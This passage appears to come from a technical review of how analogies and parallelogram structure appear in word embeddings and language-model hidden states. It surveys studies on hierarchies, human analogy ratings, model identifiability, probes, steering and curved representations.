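For water and Celsius temperatures, the correlation was 0.62. Shuffling the pairing gave an average correlation of 0.31, and 95% of shuffles were below about 0.41. The shuffled average is well above zero because two offsets that share a word tend to be similar whatever the pairing. But the matching offsets had an average cosine of only 0.07, so a parallelogram rule would fail here even though the two domains clearly resemble each other.

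Cowley and colleagues then tested three metaphors, with pairs such as attack : criticise and digest : comprehend, using texts in which every word had its literal meaning. They also compared five professions with the same six roles, so that doctor, patient and clinic matched lawyer, client and law firm. The table gives the results at layer 10.

| Domains | Cosine of matching offsets | 95th percentile when shuffled | Arrangement beats the baseline |
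|---|---|---|---|
| Size and importance | 0.234 | 0.120 | Yes |
| War and argument | 0.120 | 0.075 | Yes |
| Food and ideas | 0.110 | 0.068 | Yes, but not without one weak pair |
| Professions (mean of 10 comparisons) | 0.363 | 0.203 | In 2 of 10 comparisons |

The metaphor result is strongest for war and argument. It held at every layer after the 30% of pairs with the least reliable vectors were removed, and it also appeared in two larger models. The result for size and importance may have a flaw. To keep words like "sizable" and "colossal" distinct, the instructions for generating the texts named each word's neighbours on its own scale. Because the two scales run in parallel, this could have put some of the matching order into the texts.

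The professions show the opposite pattern from the metaphors. Their arrangement rarely beat the baseline, and if the ten tests were independent, two or more would pass by chance about 9% of the time. With only six roles, the test also has little power. But their matching offsets were the most parallel in the table, and doctor : patient :: lawyer : client is the kind of analogy the parallelogram is meant to describe. Even so, when two offsets of equal length have a cosine of 0.363, the difference between them is 1.13 times as long as either offset. Some of that similarity may come from word classes, since shuffling the roles mixes people with places and documents. A stricter baseline would compare doctor : clinic only with other pairs of a person and a place.

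The study by Cowley and colleagues measures arrangement and direction, not retrieval or a residual. They suggest that similar arrangements help a model compare distant subjects, but they did not test whether the models use them.

### Hierarchies from co-occurrence

The attribute model, which Matthieu Wyart co-authored, left hierarchies as an open problem. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) addresses them. It assumes that words co-occur more often when they are closer together in the WordNet hierarchy, where a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism. For a tree of organisms, each extra step reduced the co-occurrence statistic by about 71%.

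Nava and Wyart used this assumption to derive the main directions of the word vectors. One direction depends only on depth in the tree. Of the others, the strongest separates the largest branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish or flowers from trees. They compared these predictions with vectors built from co-occurrence counts and with Gemma 2B's output vectors, using many trees of 15 words each. Both kinds of vectors matched the predicted directions much better than they did when the researchers shuffled the words. They compared whole sets of directions and did not test analogies or measure a residual.

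Their formula also shows why hierarchies are hard for the parallelogram. If the dot product of two word vectors depends only on the number of steps between them, then

$$(\text{bird}-\text{fish})\cdot(\text{tree}-\text{flower})=0$$

because each of the four dot products in the expansion joins words four steps apart, and they cancel. For animal : bird and plant : tree, the fitted formula gives a cosine of about 0.03. So even perfectly regular statistics, with no noise at all, would give these "is a" relations almost no common offset. In word2vec, the average cosine for lexicographic relations, some of which are of this type, was 0.031. Such a close match is partly luck, but the theory does predict that these analogies should fail.

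Nava and Wyart also re-examined a claim from a later paper by Park's group, that the step from animal to bird is exactly at right angles to the vector for animal. Moving along this step would then change the kind of animal without weakening the word's association with animals. In Gemma, the cosines between such steps and their parent concepts were close to zero. They were also close to zero for vectors made from the co-occurrence formula alone, but these angles were only approximately right angles, even without noise. Near-right angles in a language model are therefore weak evidence that the model follows an exact rule, since ordinary word statistics would produce them too.

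### Analogies that people make and prefer

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths tested the parallelogram as a theory of how people complete analogies. They found that it predicted the most popular answers fairly well, but simple similarity to the third word better predicted the full range of answers. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the theory or people's answers were at fault.

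Liu and colleagues gave the same 846 problems to six language models and had 390 people rate how well the human and machine answers preserved the relation. Answers from five of the six models got higher average ratings than people's answers, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. People's less common answers accounted for the difference. When the researchers compared only the most frequent answer to each problem, no model did significantly better than people.

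As a retrieval test, they then ranked all 2.2 million words in a set of GloVe vectors by each rule and looked up where the actual answers fell. Similarity had the better average rank for both people and models, which matches the older result. But a few very bad misses dominate the average. For human answers, 1% of the completions accounted for half of the parallelogram's average rank. The parallelogram placed more answers than similarity did within cutoffs up to rank 33 for people and rank 80 for models.

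The ratings favoured the parallelogram more clearly. Liu and colleagues used the cosine between the two offsets in GloVe to measure how closely their directions matched. Models' answers tended to be rated higher than people's where their offsets were more parallel (standardised coefficient 0.205). Greater similarity to the third word went with slightly lower ratings (−0.097). The two studies are compatible, because a rule can describe which analogies people prefer without describing how they come up with them. The effect is modest. Across individual analogies, the cosine correlated with the rating at 0.19, accounting for less than 4% of the variance.

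Retraining the GloVe vectors to form better parallelograms raised the share of human answers that matched the parallelogram's first choice from 4.8% to 9.8%, and the share of the models' answers that did so from 6.3% to 13.0%. The retraining used word pairs that did not appear in the test answers.

Despite the paper's title, the support for the parallelogram comes from the models' answers, not their vectors. Liu and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on the hidden states of four of the models. GloVe's cosines predicted the ratings with a coefficient of 0.193, while the coefficients for the models' own cosines ranged from 0.033 to 0.094 for words in isolation and were lower still for words inside the analogy. A model can evidently give answers that fit a parallelogram in GloVe even when there is little sign of one in its own hidden states. But the measurement used raw hidden states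 pooled over many layers, and in Llama-2-7b the concept heads recovered relations that the raw states partly hid. Nobody has yet checked whether the same projection would bring the models' cosines closer to people's ratings.

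## What exact and approximate relations would tell an interpreter

Interpreters, researchers who try to explain a language model's behaviour from its internal vectors, want to know what a parallelogram implies about the text the model will produce. For output vectors, the implication follows directly from the formula that turns vectors into probabilities, but for hidden states in the middle layers it depends on everything the later layers do.

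### Equal odds in every context

Let h be the final hidden state after some text s, and let each token's name stand for its output vector. The model computes the probability of the next token y with the softmax:

$$p(y\mid s)=\frac{e^{h\cdot y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{h\cdot y'}}$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{king}\mid s)}{p(\text{man}\mid s)}=h\cdot(\text{king}-\text{man})$$

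If king − man exactly equals queen − woman, the odds of king against man equal the odds of queen against woman after every possible text. The earlier layers can't change this, because they only affect the hidden state h, and the equality holds for every h.

If the vectors for king, man, queen and woman form an exact parallelogram, a model must give king against man the same odds as queen against woman in every context. Real text doesn't follow this rule. After "In chess, castling moves a rook and the", the next word is almost certainly "king". Suppose the true probabilities are 0.9 for king, 0.01 for queen, and 0.0001 each for man and woman. The odds are then 9,000 to 1 for king against man but only 100 to 1 for queen against woman, so the model has to get at least one of these four probabilities wrong.

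After "Bohemian Rhapsody is a song by the band", the mismatch goes the other way. Queen might be 10,000 times as likely as Woman, while King is only twice as likely as Man. (Many models have separate tokens for capitalised words, so this example is about a second set of four vectors.)

Allowing the parallel offsets to differ in length, which makes a trapezoid, doesn't solve the problem. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that two output offsets are parallel, within the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the two log-odds keep a fixed ratio β in every context. The odds are equal when β = 1. In the chess example, the log-odds of queen against woman are about half those of king against man. If the lower-case words behaved like the capitalised ones, the band example would need a ratio of about 13, so no single β could fit both.

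The lemma doesn't depend on what the strings mean. As Marconato and colleagues point out, the offsets between random strings of characters could be parallel too. Exactly parallel offsets would establish a strict symmetry in the model's predictions, but the interpreter would still have to show that the symmetry corresponds to a concept.

### How far a small residual can move the odds

When the relation is only approximate, subtracting one pair's log-odds from the other's leaves the hidden state multiplied by the residual:

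$$\log\frac{p(\text{king}\mid s)}{p(\text{man}\mid s)}-\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid s)}{p(\text{woman}\mid s)}=h\cdot r,\qquad r=\text{woman}-\text{man}+\text{king}-\text{queen}$$

A small residual r does not guarantee similar behaviour, because the gap also depends on the hidden state h. The residual is the same in every context, but h changes with the text. The gap is at most the length of h times the length of r. If h has length 10 and r has length 0.2, the gap can reach 2, which is a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 in the odds. King could then be 74 times as likely as man while queen is 10 times as likely as woman.

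If h and r pointed in unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions, the gap would typically be only about 2/√4,096 ≈ 0.03, or 3% in the odds. But aligning them can lower the training loss in contexts where the analogy fails. In the chess example, a hidden state of length 10 can produce the required gap of log 90 ≈ 4.5 only if the residual is at least 0.45 long and points largely along the hidden state. The gap can then be tiny on average over ordinary text but large in chess articles. Interpreters can check this by computing h · r for many real texts and seeing where it is largest.

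The length of the residual means little by itself, because doubling every hidden state and halving every output vector halves the residual but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### What equivalent models must share

Doubling and halving is one example of a change that keeps all the dot products the same. More generally, we can multiply every hidden state by any invertible matrix A and every output vector by the inverse of A's transpose. Exact parallelograms still hold, as they do when we rescale skip-gram's word and context vectors, and the gap h · r stays the same, but cosines between offsets can change. For example, dividing the last two coordinates of every output vector by ten raises the cosine between the offsets (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) from 0.2 to 0.96. The predictions stay the same if we also multiply those coordinates of every hidden state by ten.

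Marconato and colleagues studied which linear properties must be shared by all next-token predictors that have the same vocabulary and give exactly the same probabilities after every text. If two such models have the same number of dimensions, and the hidden states and output offsets of at least one of them span the whole space, then their vectors differ only by an invertible linear map like A. Output offsets that are parallel in one model are then also parallel in the other.

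Without the spanning condition, the guarantee covers only the part of the space that affects predictions. If the hidden states never use a dimension, the output vectors can have any values there without changing the predictions. Two models could therefore make the same predictions on every text even if the output vectors form a perfect parallelogram in one model and a badly distorted one in the other.

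Another property in the paper concerns how a model's hidden state changes when a question such as "Is the text written in English?" is added to a text. A model has this property if, in the directions relevant to the answer, the hidden state after the question is always a fixed matrix times the hidden state before it, plus a fixed vector. A linear function of the hidden state before the question then predicts the odds of "yes" against "no". Marconato and colleagues prove that either all equivalent models have this property or none do, provided that the relevant directions are among those that affect predictions.

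They also observe that published plots show parallel lines in the vectors as a whole, which is more than their theorem guarantees when the spanning condition fails. Large distortions in the unused directions would dominate such plots, so the distortions must be small. Perhaps the chosen dimension satisfies the condition, or the training method favours vectors with little distortion. If the training method favours particular coordinates, a high cosine may be a real regularity of trained models even though the predictions don't require it.

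### Models that are only nearly equivalent

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same probabilities. It would be natural to expect nearly equal predictions to give nearly the same geometry, but a model with four words and two dimensions shows why this can fail. Put the output vectors of man, woman, king and queen at three times (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and let the hidden state be the unscaled corner of the correct word. A second model is the same except that woman and queen have swapped corners. Where the correct word is "man", the probabilities are:

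| Model | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| Woman and queen swapped | 99.5% | 0.0006% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the swapped model is only 0.015. Yet woman − man exactly equals queen − king in the original, while these offsets are at right angles in the swapped model. The swapped model has a different exact analogy, man : king :: queen : woman.

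*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version by permuting the output vectors and making them longer. In a simulation, as the vectors' length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence between the two models fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their vectors, which is 1 when one set is a linear transformation of the other, never exceeded 0.001. The divergence fell because longer output vectors make each model almost certain of the correct token, and disagreements about very unlikely tokens add little to the divergence.

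They also trained two image classifiers with two-dimensional vectors on the same ten classes. In one, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a correlation of only 0.55. However, the divergence between them was about 1.1, so they show that equally good models can have different geometry, but not that models with nearly identical predictions can. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar vectors, so the worst case may be rare in large models.

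*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. If the logit distance between two models is small enough, their hidden states must be close to linear transformations of each other. A logit is the dot product h · y before the softmax. The distance is calculated by summing the squared differences between the two models' logits over all tokens, averaging over texts and taking the square root. In the four-word example it is 8.5, so it detects the swap that the divergence almost misses.

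If every token's probability stays at or above some minimum τ, the divergence also limits the logit distance, but the limit is too loose to help. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000. Even at that maximum, a divergence of one millionth guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 23. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) relate this to distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's predictions. Students trained to minimise the divergence could match the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear function could read from the teacher's vectors. Students trained to match logits kept more of those concepts. An interpreter who finds a direction in one model therefore has to look for it again in another, even if the two perform equally well.

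### Dependence that reflects meaning

Limited dimension forces exact dependences on any large vocabulary, so an interpreter needs some way to tell them from meaningful ones. Quigley supplies a test. Suppose a linear function returns exactly 1 for every word with some property and 0 for every other word. Applying it to both sides of a dependence $\sum_i c_i v_i=0$ gives

$$\sum_i c_i\,P(i)=0$$

where P(i) is 1 if word i has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficients of the words that have the property must add up to zero. If they don't, no such function exists.

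Take the exact parallelogram woman − man + king − queen = 0, and replace each word with 1 if it has a given property and 0 if it doesn't. "Female" gives 1 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 0 and "royal" gives 0 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the parallelogram is compatible with both. "Shares its name with the band that recorded Bohemian Rhapsody" is true only of queen and gives −1. No linear function of the embeddings can therefore match that property exactly on all four words, though a straight line can still separate queen's corner from the other three. When limited dimension forces a linear dependence on hundreds of unrelated words, ordinary properties will usually fail the same test, because nothing makes the coefficients of the words with the property sum to zero.

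Quigley found no exact functions in the GloVe and word2vec vectors, though the vectors had enough dimensions for them. By his formula, 76 everyday properties of 532 words need 76 dimensions, if the functions may include a constant, and 171 WordNet categories need 165. When he trained new vectors directly on the table of properties, exact functions appeared at the first number of dimensions he tested above each minimum. At 300 dimensions, vectors with exact linear functions could retain 98–99% of the original variance for the everyday properties and 80–83% for WordNet. That training used the correct labels for every word, so it shows that exact functions and most of the distributional information fit in the same space. It remains open whether the functions would work for new words or could arise from text alone.

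Vectors learned from noisy text satisfy no exact condition, as expected, so comparing them with random vectors is more informative. GloVe's median errors, where 0 is exact, were 0.51 for the everyday properties and 0.89 for WordNet, compared with about 0.66 and 0.98 for random vectors. The trained vectors contain information about these properties, but some of the apparent fit comes from having 300 adjustable coefficients. The labels are also imperfect, because a property counted as false unless at least five people had mentioned it.

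The random vectors also show how easily a probe can mislead. A linear probe is a linear function fitted to predict a property from a vector, usually with a threshold. All the everyday properties were perfectly separable in GloVe and word2vec, but also in the random vectors, because 300 dimensions offer so many ways to divide 532 words. On WordNet, with 6,271 words, GloVe separated 159 of the 171 categories and random vectors only 87, so perfect separation is evidence about meaning only in the WordNet test.

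The difference between exact functions and separation matters when a system combines properties. Quigley shows that exact outputs can go directly into fixed matrices for "and", "or" and "not". If a function returns 0.8 instead of 1 for true statements, the same procedure gives 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 for ten true statements joined by "and". Rounding each output to 0 or 1 first would prevent this if every output fell on the correct side of the threshold. The study covers only fixed word vectors, so it doesn't show whether the hidden states of language models are closer to exact.

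### Shared, average and usable directions

A sentence such as "the model has a past-tense direction" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| All the offsets share one direction | Cosines near 1 for pairs that were not used to find the direction, or log-odds that keep a fixed ratio in every context tested |
| The offsets point that way on average | A mean cosine with a direction computed from other pairs, clearly higher than for shuffled pairs |
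| The direction can retrieve a word | More correct answers with the direction than without it, on new pairs and with the input words allowed |

Exact parallelograms would establish all of these claims at once, but weaker evidence can support one claim without supporting the others. In word2vec, the offsets for inflections have an average cosine of about 0.53 with the mean of the other offsets, which supports an average direction but contradicts a single direction shared by every pair. Kennedy and colleagues' boundaries helped to retrieve words even though each boundary depended only on the two classes, not on how their words were paired, so successful retrieval doesn't establish that matching pairs have parallel offsets.

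A probe requires none of these claims, only a boundary between words with the property and words without it. Steering and removal demand more.

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state to change what the model writes. If we add α times a direction u of length 1 just before the softmax, the log-odds of each pair change by α u · o, where o is the offset between the pair's output vectors. If the offsets are identical, the log-odds of every pair change by the same amount. If the offsets all have length 1 but their cosines with u range from 0.3 to 0.7, setting α = 5 multiplies the odds by 4.5 for the pair with the lowest cosine and by 33 for the pair with the highest. An average direction can therefore shift most pairs as intended, but a researcher can't predict the effect on a particular pair without measuring it.

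Steering can also have different effects in two equivalent models, even though they produce identical text when unsteered. With the earlier offsets (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), adding the first to the hidden state raises the log-odds of its own pair by 5 and those of the other pair by 1. In the equivalent model, where the last two coordinates of the output vectors are ten times smaller, adding its first offset raises them by 1.04 and 1. Exactly parallel offsets avoid this problem, because the ratio between the two changes is the same in every equivalent model that satisfies the spanning condition. Steering with a difference between two hidden states, instead of two output vectors, also avoids it, because that difference transforms in the same way as the hidden state it is added to.

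To remove a concept, a researcher can subtract the component along u from every hidden state. If all the offsets are exactly parallel to u, this sets every pair's log-odds to zero, so the two words become equally likely in every context. If a pair's offset has a cosine of 0.53 with u, the part at right angles to u remains, and it has √(1 − 0.53²) ≈ 85% of the original length. Which word is more likely can then still depend on the context, and a new probe may still find the concept. So removing an average direction, even one that steers well, can erase a concept completely only if all the offsets are parallel to it.

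### Curved representations

For some concepts, an interpreter may need to look for a curve instead of a better straight direction. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 hidden states for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities. Weekdays and months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves.

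They then measured how far apart each pair of answers was on the output curve and correlated this with the pair's distance in the hidden states.

| Task | Distance along the hidden-state curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations along the curve are less impressive than they look. If two curves pass through the same points in the same order, with roughly even spacing, the distance between any two points along either curve depends mostly on the number of steps between them. The two sets of distances will then correlate almost perfectly, whatever shape the curves have.

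The steering experiment is better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the hidden state from the average for one answer to the average for another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between values that weren't neighbours, and near the middle the combined probability of all unrelated tokens was sometimes higher than that of any single answer.

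A flat circle explains only part of this. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the hidden state is only 22% as far from the centre as a real weekday, so the preference for any day is weak, and unrelated tokens can together outweigh any single day. But the line still passes Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order, so a flat circle doesn't explain the jumps. They suggest that the loop bends through more than two dimensions, as it would if it included the faster waves that Karkada and colleagues derived for the months. In the extreme case, where all seven averages are equally far apart, the midpoint is closer to Monday and Thursday than to any other day, and the answer jumps straight from one to the other. The layers after layer 28 could also contribute to the jumps.

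On the circle of months, the twelve steps from each month to the next add up to zero, so "next month" has no average direction even though the relation is perfectly regular. An interpreter who tested only winter months might conclude that it is a single direction, because neighbouring steps such as January to February and February to March have a cosine of 0.87. Test pairs therefore have to cover the whole range of a concept.

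Wurgaft and colleagues want steering to be a search for the right geometry instead of the right direction. Their results support this for concepts with many ordered values, when the intermediate states matter. Both of their methods end at the same hidden state, so someone who only wants to replace Monday with Thursday gains nothing from following the curve. A concept with two values, such as singular and plural, has no intermediate values to pass through. Whether one direction works for such a concept depends on how parallel the offsets of different word pairs are, which Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test.
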